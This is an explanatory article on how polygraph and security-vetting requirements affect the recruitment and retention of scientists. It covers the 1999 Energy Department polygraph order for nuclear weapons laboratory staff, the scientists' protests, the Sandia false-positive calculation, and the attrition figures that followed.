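# Effects of polygraph and vetting requirements on recruiting and retaining scientists

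## How scientists are vetted and how its effect on staffing is measured

People in the United States have argued about whether stricter vetting makes employers lose scientists they need, and how many, since 1999, when the Energy Department ordered lie-detector tests for scientists who work on nuclear weapons. Personnel vetting means all the checks that an employer or government makes on a person before and during access to sensitive work. Its purpose is to keep spies and careless people away from secrets, but it may also drive away people who are neither, since good physicists and computer scientists usually have other offers. The question now matters to AI companies too. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the US National Security Agency was considering a clearance requirement for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA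 weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*).

### Investigation, clearance and polygraph

A background investigation examines a person's history, finances, contacts and conduct. Officials called adjudicators use it to decide whether to grant a security clearance, which is the government's decision that the person may have access to classified information. Scientists need a Q clearance, the Energy Department's higher level, to see Top Secret material or Secret data on the design of nuclear weapons.

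Adjudicators have a good deal of discretion. Posard, Ellinger and colleagues, in *Updating Personnel Vetting and Security Clearance Guidelines for Future Generations*, a RAND study, count 13 guidelines, which run from allegiance and foreign influence to debt, drugs and alcohol. Under these the government lists 80 conditions that raise a concern and 64 that can offset one. Adjudicators weigh everything together under what the government calls the "whole-person" concept, so a large debt counts for less if the applicant lost a job and is making an honest effort to repay. Checks go on after the clearance arrives. Investigators used to repeat the inquiry periodically, but automated monitoring of records, known as continuous vetting, has largely replaced that, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal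 2026. (The council is the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.)

The polygraph is separate from the clearance, and many people hold a clearance without ever taking one. The instrument records breathing, sweating and heart activity while a person answers yes-or-no questions. An examiner infers deception when the person reacts more strongly to some questions than to others, so the instrument itself does not detect lies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). At the Energy Department in 2001, most people in posts subject to the test already had a job and a clearance. The test helped to decide whether they could see particular information, according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. A scientist could therefore object to the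 polygraph but not to the clearance.

In a specific-incident polygraph test, the examiner asks about a known event, such as a missing file. In a screening test there is no known incident, and the examiner asks applicants or employees whether they have ever done a certain kind of thing. Screening is harder, partly because an examiner investigating a known event can sometimes use details that only the culprit would know. In the National Research Council's example, a burglar should react to the mention of the window he climbed through. Nobody can build such a test around an act of espionage that may never have occurred. Generic screening questions are also vague. A physicist who has discussed work at conferences for twenty years may not know whether the truthful answer to "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" is no. The National Academies concluded that screening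 tests were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on.

Polygraph tests also differ in scope. Under the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), a counterintelligence-scope polygraph covers six topics: spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorized foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to or malicious misuse of government information or defense systems. Examiners may not ask about thoughts or beliefs, or about conduct unrelated to counterintelligence. The Central Intelligence Agency uses the polygraph to check the findings of a background investigation that covers an applicant's whole life and character. Someone willing to answer questions about sabotage may well refuse to discuss past drug use, so evidence about one kind of test applies only weakly to the other. The two scopes can overlap in practice. One public commenter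 on the 2006 rule complained that the department's question format allowed a "fishing expedition" beyond national security; the department disagreed and kept the format.

### An Energy Department examination, step by step

The National Research Council described the department's procedure as it stood in 2001. The employee received written notice at least ten working days ahead and could consult a lawyer, but the lawyer could not be in the room. The session opened with a pretest interview, in which the examiner obtained consent, explained the instrument, went through the test questions in detail and had the employee answer them.

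The examiner then placed one flexible tube around the upper chest and another around the abdomen to record breathing, plates on two fingers to record sweating, and an ordinary blood pressure cuff on the upper arm. A camera recorded the session, and a supervisor watched from elsewhere.

Relevant questions are the ones that matter to the examiner, such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" Almost anyone might tense up at these, so the examiner compares the reactions with those to control questions (also called comparison questions). The department normally began with a format called the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, in which the control questions are directed lies, meaning that the examiner tells the employee to deny something everyone has done, such as lying while growing up. In theory, an honest person will react more strongly to the directed lie and a spy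 more strongly to the question about spying. But an honest person who is more alarmed by the espionage question will produce the same pattern as a spy, and if the examiner then marks that person as deceptive, the result is a false positive.

Each run through the questions took four to seven minutes, and an examination could include many runs. When nothing needed resolving, the session averaged about two and a half hours. Examiners scored each reaction on a seven-point scale, added up the scores and compared the totals with preset thresholds. The original examiner, a peer, a supervisor and a quality-control examiner all evaluated the data. The result was "no significant response", "significant response", or "no opinion" if the data were too poor to judge.

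Under the rule of the time, as the National Research Council reprints it, the examiner first interviewed an employee who had a significant response about whatever remained unresolved. If serious questions remained, the department had to offer a second polygraph. If that did not settle them, it had to open a comprehensive investigation, with the test result as a lead. The counterintelligence office then reviewed the whole file and recommended for or against access. The department could not dismiss or discipline anyone solely because of a polygraph result, and the 2006 rule kept that limit.

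The 2006 rule sets firmer consequences for refusing a required test. An applicant who refuses cannot have the post. An employee who refuses loses access to the protected information, and the department may reassign them. The department may not note the refusal in a federal employee's personnel file, which protects the employee but prevents anyone from counting refusals from those files. The testing program was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

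### Four ways to lose a scientist

Vetting can shrink a scientific staff in four ways: people do not apply, they withdraw while waiting, the employer or government rejects them, or they leave after being hired. Each loss should appear in a different statistic, and all four are easy to misread.

The hardest loss to measure is that of scientists who are deterred from applying. Energy Department job notices are supposed to mention the polygraph, so a scientist can read the notice, decide not to apply, and leave no record. The number of applications is an unreliable measure of this loss because it also falls when private firms raise salaries or the laboratory advertises fewer posts, and it can hold steady while the strongest candidates go elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the National Academies listed deterring applications from poor security risks among the polygraph's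 possible uses, so even a fall clearly caused by vetting would include some people the employer did not want to hire.

There is no record of people who decide not to apply, so researchers often ask people what they would do. These stated intentions should be treated separately from counts of actual behavior. Employees can tell a survey they would quit over a polygraph without having to follow through, and those who want the policy dropped have a reason to say so. Actually quitting can mean selling a house, moving a family and giving up a specialty that few other employers want. Surveys can also underestimate losses, since someone who sincerely says that vetting is no obstacle may still take another job in the sixth month of waiting. Surveys are useful for finding out who objects and to what, but it is a mistake to forecast that a third of employees will leave because a third say they would.

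Withdrawals depend heavily on the wait, and published waiting times vary with what they measure. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruiting site for people with clearances, put the full process for defense industry applicants at 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. The Performance Accountability Council's figure for the group of cases that includes Top Secret clearances is 60 days, but it covers only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures from a sample of agencies that included the Energy Department were inaccurate, and that much of what the government published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. But the Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers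 going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies had supplied data.

A count of withdrawals also does not show why candidates withdrew. A candidate who gives up after seven months may have had no objection to any question but needed a salary. Faster processing would have kept this candidate, while dropping the polygraph might have made no difference.

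The failure rate measures rejections, but the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. Posard and colleagues report that the government denied an average of 3 percent of clearance applications a year between 2012 and 2017. That figure leaves out anyone who withdrew on sensing trouble. It also describes a population that is overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, which GAO says accounts for about 93 percent of the people eligible for sensitive posts. Polygraph failures can be defined in even more ways. An agency could count every initial significant response, add the "no opinion" results, or count only the people it finally turned away after retests and interviews, and these could give very different rates for the same year. A failure rate also does not separate false positives from people who admitted to something serious during the interview.

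Posard and colleagues found no public database of the reasons for rejection. The nearest substitute is a set of appeal decisions for contractor employees, in which money problems came up in 904 cases in 2019 and foreign influence in 229. These cases cover only people who needed a clearance for a contractor job, were refused, and appealed, so they don't show that debt is the main obstacle for scientists. The pattern might be quite different at a physics laboratory where many staff have foreign colleagues and relatives.

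The attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, is the most reliable of the four figures because payroll offices already count departures. But it combines resignations in protest with retirements, layoffs and ordinary job changes, and a rate for a whole laboratory can obscure heavy losses in one small division. It also excludes people who give up sensitive work but stay on the payroll, such as a weapons designer who moves to unclassified research to avoid a polygraph. A new rule may also lead people who were about to retire to leave a year early, causing a sharp rise in the rate and then a dip that few people notice.

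### What would show that the rule was the cause

If departures jump in the year after a polygraph order, other events may have contributed. Congress may have cut the budget, prosecutors may have charged a colleague, or a technology boom may have raised salaries in a nearby city. A before-and-after count cannot separate their effects from those of the polygraph. A better comparison uses two similar groups, one subject to the new requirement and one not, with figures for both before and after it began.

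In an invented example, a laboratory employs 1,000 scientists and refills every vacancy. In January it starts to polygraph the 200 who design weapons, but not the other 800. In the same month, a software company opens nearby and begins to hire.

| Invented figures | Left in the year before | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scientists who face the polygraph | 10 (5%) | 18 (9%) |
| 800 scientists who do not | 40 (5%) | 56 (7%) |
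| Whole laboratory | 50 | 74 |

Departures rose by 24 after the polygraph was introduced, but attrition also rose by two percentage points among scientists who did not face it. Had attrition among the designers risen by the same amount, 7 percent of them, or 14 people, would have left. Instead 18 left, so the polygraph's estimated effect is 4 departures, a sixth of the total increase. Even that estimate is shaky, because in a group of 200 with a true attrition rate of 7 percent, chance alone would produce 18 or more departures in about one year out of six. Saying much more would require figures from several years or several laboratories.

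The method also assumes that, without the polygraph, departure rates in the two groups would have risen and fallen together. They might not have, because the software company may want weapons designers, who write large simulations, more than chemists. The comparison would then wrongly attribute the effect of the company's hiring to the polygraph. Some of the 800 in the untested group may also leave because they expect to be tested next, which would make the polygraph's effect look smaller than it was. Figures from earlier years help with the first problem because they show whether the two groups' departure rates usually rise and fall together. Adding a comparison group at an employer where nobody expects a polygraph helps with the second.

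The same approach works for applications, if an employer keeps separate counts for posts with and without the requirement. It also guards against the opposite mistake of overlooking a real effect. If the invented order had come during a recession, when there was no software company to join and few other jobs, attrition might have dropped to 3 percent among the untested scientists and stayed at 5 percent among the designers. A manager who looked only at the designers would have seen no change and concluded that the polygraph had no effect on attrition.

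## The 1999 polygraph order and the scientists' protests

The order grew out of a spy scare at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Reviewers had criticized security there for years. In 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service, intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the laboratories. President Clinton told the Energy Department to rebuild its counterintelligence program and consider using the polygraph.

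Public attention settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Representative Ellen Tauscher of California pointed out, in a letter her office released in September 1999, that Lee had both passed and failed FBI polygraph tests. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, alleging that in 1993 and 1994 he had moved secret files from the secure part of the Los Alamos computer network to the open part (Daukantas, *Energy labs tighten up*). Prosecutors alleged that he meant to injure the United States and help a foreign nation (Nextgov, *Lee indictment ignites polygraph, security debate*, 1999), but they did not charge him with espionage. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping defense information, and the government dropped the other 58. Three years later, a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing was still not sure that anyone had proved or disproved many of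 the 1999 allegations.

In March 1999 the Department of Energy ordered polygraphs for its federal employees in certain sensitive posts, but most people in the riskiest programs worked for the contractors that ran the laboratories. On August 18 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson proposed extending the tests to contractor employees. The proposed rule, *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), listed eight categories of eligible posts, including those with access to designated information about the design and operation of nuclear weapons. The tests would be limited to counterintelligence, with no questions about private life. The department called them voluntary, although anyone who refused could lose access to the work.

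Officials held hearings at Livermore, Albuquerque, Los Alamos and Washington between September 14 and 22. On October 5, a day after the comment period was due to end, Congress settled much of the argument by statute. Section 3154 of the defense authorization act required polygraphs for people in special access programs, which are unusually secret projects, and for people with access to large quantities of weapons-grade nuclear material. It also required the department to plan for testing people with nuclear explosive duties and people with access to sensitive intelligence.

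The final rule, also titled *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), followed on December 17. In it, the department said the statute did not allow it to accept arguments against having a polygraph program at all. The protesters won some changes in procedure. Employees would get ten working days' notice instead of 48 hours, and the department added a medical exemption. It also dropped an exemption for certain presidential appointees and deleted the word "voluntary" from the section on consent, after many commenters objected to its use.

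### How many people the order covered

Published figures for the number of people covered range from a few hundred to 13,000, mostly because they count different things. There are at least three figures for the August proposal alone. The Congressional Research Service gives about 3,000, Saldarini's (1999) *DOE backs off on lie-detector tests* gives more than 5,000, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Agency shrinks plan to protect US secrets* gives as many as 12,000. The proposal contained no total. It made everyone in the eight categories "eligible" and left officials to choose the posts later, so the higher figures may include everyone eligible and the lower ones only the people officials expected to choose.

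The figure of 13,000 refers to the October statute. Tauscher, who helped draft the provision, thought it covered no more than a few hundred people. She seems to have counted only those with "special access" to secrets, but the law also named larger programs.

Richardson cut the plan back in December, announcing that testing about 800 people would be enough and that he would ask Congress to change the law to match. Edward Curran, the department's head of counterintelligence, later gave the exact number as 868, according to Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000).

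| People | What the figure counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | Those the department first intended to test | Congressional Research Service |
| More than 5,000 | Those in sensitive posts under the August proposal | Saldarini |
| Up to 12,000 | Scientists and contractors under the first plan | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 13,000 | Those covered by the October statute | Congressional Research Service |
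| About 800 (868) | Those Richardson chose to test after narrowing the plan | Congressional Research Service, Government Executive |

The cut could be reversed, because the final rule kept all eight categories and the department promised to review the program after twelve months. A weapons designer outside the 800 could therefore still expect to be tested later, so the untested scientists of these years make a poor comparison group.

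### Petitions, hearings and Tauscher's letter

Saldarini reported in *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* that more than 300 nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the tests, arguing that polygraphs are unreliable. Daukantas reported that the Society of Professional Scientists and Engineers, an employee rights group at Livermore, collected 466 signatures from weapons laboratory workers on a web petition. Some employees wore "Just Say No to Polygraphs" buttons. The department received 105 written comments and heard 87 speakers, and nearly all the scientists who spoke were critical.

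These numbers indicate broad opposition, especially among the designers, whom the department most needed to keep. They do not measure what share of the staff agreed, since people who did not mind the test had little reason to sign anything or attend a hearing. Signing against the policy was also a much weaker statement than promising to resign over it.

Tauscher wrote to Richardson on September 28 that many of the scientists at the Livermore hearing would rather retire early than face random testing. She called the plan "overly broad" and asked for a moratorium on all polygraph tests until the department had a narrower plan. She thought polygraphs could deter espionage in a small group with special access, but she objected to testing thousands of people whom nobody suspected.

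John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, had already warned in August that the proposal was causing "great anxiety" and would probably have a very strong effect on keeping and attracting employees. Some of his staff had told him they would refuse the test, and Browne admitted that he could not find unclassified jobs for them all if thousands did. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, quoted these remarks at the Washington hearing. He added in his testimony, *Statement of Steven Aftergood* (1999), that if enough employees left over the polygraph, the damage to the laboratories would be the same whether or not their fears were justified.

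All of this was prediction or stated intention, and counts of actual departures came only later. On October 26, at the hearing published as the House Committee on Commerce's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), Curran testified that the department had so far tested more than 95 federal employees, most of them counterintelligence staff. It had not yet tested any scientists, so the protesters were judging the test from published research and other agencies' experience.

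### The Sandia calculation

Sandia's *Polygraphs and Security*, dated October 21, 1999, is the most careful statement of the technical objection. A group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia wrote it after the laboratory's president, C. Paul Robinson, asked them for advice and admitted that he did not know what position the managers should take.

The group reviewed the published research. It considered 90 percent accuracy a reasonable expectation for well-controlled tests about a specific incident, but it found no adequate studies of screening. In one experiment at the Defense Department's polygraph institute, accuracy ranged from 55.6 to 83.3 percent for examinees whom the researchers had assigned to be guilty, excluding inconclusive results. The group concluded that nobody could predict the error rates of the Energy Department's program.

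To show why errors would matter anyway, they worked through an example with generous assumptions. Suppose the department tests 5,000 employees, 1 percent of them (50 people) are disloyal, and the test is right 90 percent of the time for both groups. It then catches 45 disloyal employees and misses 5, but it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 4,950 loyal employees, or 495 people.

| | Marked deceptive | Passed | Total |
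|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Loyal | 495 | 4,455 | 4,950 |
| Total | 540 | 4,460 | 5,000 |

Of the 540 people marked as deceptive, 495 (91.7 percent) are innocent, although the test is right nine times in ten. Loyal employees outnumber disloyal ones by 99 to 1, so even with a small error rate, the test flags far more loyal employees than disloyal ones.

The share of disloyal employees and the test's accuracy are both assumptions. Nobody had measured the share, and 1 percent is probably much too high. Aftergood thought that the laboratories were unlikely to contain a single saboteur and probably had no more than a few people who had improperly disclosed secrets. With 5 disloyal employees instead of 50, the test would still mark about 500 innocent people, who would make up 99 percent of those marked. Changing the accuracy has more effect on how many innocent employees are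 marked. The Sandia group cited accuracy of at most 98 percent for specific-incident cases. If screening were that good, the 5,000 tests would produce 99 false positives and 49 true ones, so two-thirds of the people marked would still be innocent.

Department officials thought that such numbers had little to do with how testing worked in practice. David Renzelman, who managed the polygraph program, told a skeptical audience at Los Alamos in September that false positives were extremely rare. *Questions about reliability of polygraph tests and clearances dominate Tuesday meeting* (1999), in the laboratory's Daily Newsbulletin, reported his figures. Of 7,461 tests that the government gave federal employees in fiscal year 1998, 110 produced significant responses, and all but four of those people could explain to the examiner what had troubled them. At the same rates, 5,000 tests would produce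 about 74 significant responses and leave about 3 people unresolved. Curran told The Christian Science Monitor that the Defense Department had tested almost 8,000 people, of whom fewer than 400 raised concerns and eight could not clear the test.

These figures are good evidence that 495 overestimated how many innocent people would end up in serious trouble. The Sandia example describes a single test, while real examiners interview people and test them again. But the figures don't show how many disloyal people passed. An examiner can reduce false positives by requiring a stronger reaction before calling anyone deceptive, but this also lets more spies through. The Sandia group had heard that the department expected only 2 percent of its tests to come out positive. They replied that no technical evidence supported such a low rate of false positives, and that a test tuned to produce it would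 probably catch few spies or none. Both sides may have been right, in which case the program was less dangerous to innocent scientists than they feared and less useful against spies than its supporters hoped.

### Why scientists feared for their careers

The 91.7 percent figure became a strong debating point, but a loyal scientist's own risk of failing in the Sandia example is 10 percent. In a similar calculation, Tauscher assumed a more optimistic 95 percent accuracy and got 50 false positives for every 1,000 people tested. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the people who are wrongly flagged.

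Formally, the department could not dismiss anyone solely because of a polygraph result. But the scientists who spoke at Livermore still feared that a false positive could end a career as quickly as a guilty verdict, according to Tauscher. An innocent person who fails has no obvious way to recover, because an investigation cannot find evidence that someone has never spied. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico said that with so much press attention on the laboratories, the employee and the department would have to prove a negative "to a skeptical press and a partisan Congress." Browne wondered what would happen to someone who took the test several times and never passed, even though there was no other evidence against them.

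The rule also set no time limit on the evaluation that followed an unresolved test, so the wait could be long. Commenters asked for a limit, but the Department of Energy refused, saying that a deadline might produce an incomplete evaluation. It promised not to deny anyone access until the evaluation was complete, but it could suspend access before then if it saw a serious security concern. Even a temporary suspension could stop most of a weapons designer's work.

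Moving to other work was often unrealistic. The Sandia group pointed out that weapons work is so specialized that an equivalent unclassified job might not exist. In the final rule, the department conceded that it might have no reasonable choice but to end the employment of a federal employee who lost access and whose skills were tied to one sensitive program. At the September meeting in Los Alamos, one employee asked for a written promise that a false positive would not count against anyone when the laboratory next reduced its workforce. A manager choosing whom to lay off could hold a polygraph result against someone without giving it as the reason.

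### Distrust, and the vetting that scientists accepted

Browne heard two themes in the testimony, the polygraph's scientific validity and trust. A more accurate test would have answered the first objection but not the second. Many speakers had spent their careers on national security and had already been through thorough background investigations. They saw the new test as a sign that the government did not believe them, and felt insulted at having to take it. At least ten commenters complained to the department about a lack of trust, and several offered their military service or their work on nuclear deterrence as proof of loyalty. Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia who took part in its review, said that the staff felt like "widgets rather than highly trained scientists and engineers."

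The department replied that the polygraph was not materially different from the measures these employees already tolerated. It already investigated and periodically reinvestigated their backgrounds, monitored their financial records, restricted what they could publish and required some of them to take drug tests. The protesters could have argued that their acceptance of all these measures showed that the polygraph was different, since they objected to it.

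Many commenters asked for more vetting of the ordinary kind, including more frequent background investigations, checks on bank accounts for unusual payments, larger security staffs, and searches of employees entering and leaving. Some suggested sting operations. The department turned most of this down, partly because constant monitoring of everyone would be more intrusive than an occasional polygraph. The Sandia group wanted stricter clearances. They regretted that the FBI no longer carried out background investigations, as it once had for all employees and contractors, and they asked for more Q clearances, both in the laboratories and among the people who investigate applicants and manage the clearance database. They also wanted tighter limits on who could see which secrets, to reduce the harm a single insider could do.

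Opposition to the polygraph was therefore not opposition to vetting, and the 1999 protests are not evidence that scientists will reject background checks. They are also weak evidence that scientists will accept them, because everyone at these hearings who held a clearance had agreed to the process years before, and physicists who disliked the idea had presumably gone to work elsewhere. David Cooper, a manager at Livermore, said that people who come to the laboratory "understand the restrictions, or they don't come to work here." Scientists may also have been more willing to recommend additional background investigations because the alternative was a polygraph.

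### The government's case

Curran argued that the department had little protection. When he arrived in April 1998, more than 110,000 people held clearances, and seven full-time federal employees at headquarters worked on counterintelligence. He told the House Committee on Commerce that the polygraph, one of six parts of his program, was not infallible but was a valuable deterrent to people with access to secrets who might be considering espionage. He said it would also help screen applicants and give employees under suspicion a way to clear themselves. He promised to test only a small percentage of employees, and he saw the program as bringing the department into line with the intelligence agencies.

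In the final rule, the department also argued that a background investigation gives only an outside view of a person, and that fences and guards do little against a cleared employee who decides to spy. A polygraph examiner, by contrast, questions the person directly. The department did not think the test had to be perfect, because a bad result would only start further inquiry. It said it knew of no scientific studies establishing that polygraph results were unreliable as an investigative tool.

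The scientists found that last point exasperating. At the Los Alamos meeting, they asked the department to scrutinize the polygraph like any other measurement and show that it worked before using it on them. The department instead asked its critics to show that it did not work. There was so little research on screening that whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

Deterrence is the stronger part of the government's case, because it requires only that a would-be spy believe the polygraph works. But few people at a weapons laboratory did. The Sandia group noted that people with little technical training may be convinced that a polygraph detects lies, whereas their own colleagues typically had graduate degrees in the physical sciences. According to the Congressional Research Service, an expert panel that reviewed counterintelligence at the laboratories for the House intelligence committee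 in 2000 considered the polygraph an essential tool. The panel described scientists' attitudes toward it as ranging from rationally to irrationally negative, and concluded that the program would not work until the people subject to it accepted it.

The department had predicted in August that most potential employees would see the procedures as fair. By December it conceded that stricter security might affect its ability to attract and keep the best people, but it made two counterarguments. One was that the problem predated the polygraph. A commission had reported in March 1999 that the department was already in a war for talent with private industry. Competition from industry would therefore be another possible cause of any later loss of staff.

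The department also replied that the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, all used polygraphs and still hired excellent scientists. It gave no figures for this, and the comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who apply to the CIA know about the polygraph beforehand, while the weapons scientists had built careers under different terms. The expert panel remarked that a new polygraph program had never before threatened the clearances of so many existing employees. The intelligence agencies' experience might help predict how new applicants would react, but it was of little use for predicting how people already in the laboratories would.

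### After the plan was narrowed

Browne had told his staff in September that Los Alamos would carry out the final policy, and had urged them to use the hearings to shape it. On December 16, three days after the department announced the smaller plan, he gave an interview that Physics Today published as *Los Alamos Director Talks About Security Problems, Morale, and Recruiting Young Scientists* (2000). He said that for the vast majority of employees "the anxiety level has dropped a notch," although some were waiting to see how the tests would work in practice. He thought morale was not terrible but was lower than it had been. He credited the improvement partly to the cut in the number of people to be tested, from perhaps 5,000 to about 800, and partly to Richardson's promise to ease the limits on foreign visitors.

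This was one director's impression, and he had reasons to sound reassuring. It is still useful evidence because he had predicted serious losses four months earlier, and because it suggests that much of the anxiety depended on how many people faced the test. In September 2000, however, Zelicoff still described a palpable decline in morale at Sandia. Representative Heather Wilson of New Mexico, who generally favored polygraphs for counterintelligence, told Government Executive that the department had done "a terrible job" and had acted for public relations rather than security. Richardson also did not get the change in the law that he wanted. In October 2000 Congress widened the requirement to about 20,000 people.

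## Departures from the weapons laboratories, 1999 to 2001

By the autumn of 2000, a year after the hearings, the heaviest known losses were among computer scientists, and some computing groups were losing people at nearly three times the usual rate. The weapons designers had protested hardest against the polygraph, but nobody published a count of how many of them left. Browne, who had warned that the polygraph would make it much harder to keep employees, reported that attrition at Los Alamos as a whole had barely changed.

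### Attrition before the order

Good figures exist for the years just before the Energy Department's first polygraph order because Congress was already worried about losing people who understood nuclear weapons. It had set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman. The members signed their report in February 1999, a month before the order and six months before Richardson proposed testing laboratory staff.

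The Chiles Commission reported that 2.1 percent of employees left Los Alamos in 1998 for reasons other than retirement or layoffs, compared with 2.0 percent at Livermore and 2.9 percent at Sandia. With retirements and layoffs included, each laboratory lost about 6 percent of its staff a year between 1993 and 1998, when all three were shrinking after the Cold War. The journalist Katie Hafner, whose September 2000 report is the richest source on the departures that followed, put the traditional rate at about 4 percent but did not say whether that included retirements. Whether retirements and layoffs are counted greatly affects any comparison, because a rate of 12 percent is twice the commission's broader figure but about six times its narrower figures for Los Alamos and Livermore.

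Young employees also leave more often. Among Sandia employees under 35, 8 percent left in 1998, compared with just under 4 percent at each of the other two laboratories. A computing group full of young programmers might therefore have had attrition well above 4 percent in a normal year. The Chiles Commission had already heard about higher turnover in information technology and materials science, and several weapons sites had begun to adjust pay to keep these workers. The retention problem in computing had started before the department proposed to polygraph any laboratory scientist.

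### The groups that lost people

By 2000 attrition was much worse. Hafner reported rates of 11 percent in some of Sandia's computing groups and 12 percent in some parts of Livermore. The rate among scientists in the Los Alamos computing division had more than doubled in two years. The most affected group was the Advanced Computing Laboratory at Los Alamos, where 14 of 34 full-time employees (41 percent) had left in the past year or were preparing to leave.

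That 41 percent combines people who had left with people who intended to leave, and Hafner did not give the split, so it is not an attrition rate. It is still far too high to be bad luck. At 4 percent a year, a group of 34 would lose one or two people in a year, but this group would have lost seven even if half of the 14 had decided to stay.

Some of these scientists left in groups. Pete Beckman, a computer scientist who had worked on software for simulating nuclear tests, left Los Alamos in April 2000 for TurboLinux, a software company, and four colleagues went with him. Six Sandia scientists in California left together to found a company based on a sensor they had invented. When a whole team leaves for a start-up, the group's attrition rate jumps for a year, even if nobody else in the group is thinking of leaving.

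In July 2000, Los Alamos managers told the National Nuclear Security Administration, the new Energy Department agency that oversaw the laboratories, that turnover among computer scientists was twice that of other workers. They asked for permission to raise computer scientists' base salaries and to offer hiring bonuses and relocation benefits, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), an audit of staffing at the weapons sites. The agency approved the raises and bonuses the next month but refused the relocation benefits. The request shows that managers thought better pay and benefits would help keep computer scientists, although they could hope to change salaries and could not have abolished the polygraph. A Los Alamos spokesman also blamed better private offers for what The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* called "a real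 exodus" from the main computer science group.

Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser project that was over budget and behind schedule, also lost many people. Terrell's *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* cites laboratory records showing that 30 people left the laboratory between October 1999 and roughly the following summer, and another 36 transferred to other Livermore programs. The 30 who left were about 9 percent of the laser directorate's 320 employees, or about 4 percent of the 800 people, most of them on temporary assignment, who worked on the project at its largest. A Livermore spokeswoman acknowledged that certain employees had to take polygraph tests, but she attributed the resignations to the budget. Scientists did not know whether Congress would pay for the project the following year.

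There is little evidence about the weapons scientists themselves. Hoffman (2000), in *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns*, wrote that "several scientists" had abandoned weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999, and that talk of further defections had increased since. He gave no number and did not say whether they had left the laboratory or moved to other work inside it. The polygraph could have influenced them, but the department had tested no scientists by late October, so anyone who left because of the polygraph before then did so to avoid a future test.

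According to the Chiles Commission, more than 400 scientists and engineers left the weapons divisions at Los Alamos between 1993 and 1996, but only 250 of them left the laboratory. The rest, at least 150 people, transferred to other work there and would not appear in the laboratory's attrition rate.

In July 2000, *Secret costs* (Morgan 2000) quoted Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with contacts at Los Alamos. He had heard that many designers, especially the younger ones, were discussing new jobs and that older ones were discussing early retirement. This is secondhand evidence of what people said they might do at a time of anger, and nobody seems to have checked later how many left.

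### The missing hard drives

The loss of two computer hard drives at Los Alamos was a more immediate cause of the anger that summer than the polygraph. On May 7, 2000, employees noticed that the drives were missing from a vault in X Division, which designs and assesses nuclear weapons. The drives held sensitive weapons information for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, specialists who would try to disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Senior managers did not hear about the loss until June 1. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier in X Division, outside the vault. They may have been missing since January. A wildfire in May had also burned much of the town and disrupted work at the laboratory for months.

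The FBI treated X Division as a possible crime scene, putting up yellow tape and interrogating employees. Some employees were questioned by prosecutors before a grand jury, and a few took out second mortgages to pay their lawyers. Richardson asked former Republican senator Howard Baker and former Democratic congressman Lee Hamilton to find out why the lapse had happened. Baker and Hamilton delivered their findings, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), on September 25.

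The reviewers interviewed dozens of people inside and outside the department, sent out a questionnaire, read past security reviews, and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. On August 8 they held two roundtable meetings at Los Alamos with members of X Division and the search team, promising not to quote anyone by name. To avoid interfering with the criminal investigation, they did not interview anyone already identified as possibly involved. These methods are well suited to finding out how people felt and why, but poorly suited to measuring attrition, since the people at the meetings had all stayed and the review took place during the worst few months in the laboratory's recent history.

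Baker and Hamilton concluded that the Lee case, the fire and the hard drives together had "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos. They thought the effect was strongest in X Division and the search team but seemed to reach the whole laboratory. They wrote that the weapons laboratories' ability to attract and keep the best people had already eroded and was now at serious risk. They particularly criticized the authorities for treating security mistakes as criminal matters. If employees feared prison, they argued, they would stop reporting errors, and the laboratory would become less secure.

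One employee at the roundtables said that the laboratory had lost 50 percent of its "computing-science people" in three years because of "this emphasis on punishment." This is the most dramatic figure from the period and probably the least reliable. The report does not identify the group the employee meant. Losing half of a group in three years implies attrition of about 21 percent a year. If the computing division's annual attrition had risen from about 4 percent to 8 or 9 percent, it would have lost about a fifth of its staff over the same period. The employee may have meant a small group such as the Advanced Computing Laboratory, or may have been exaggerating. Hafner also gave the typical turnover in private industry as close to 25 percent a year, so a software company could lose half its programmers in three years through ordinary turnover. The three years also began in 1997, well before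 the Lee case became public or the department proposed to polygraph scientists.

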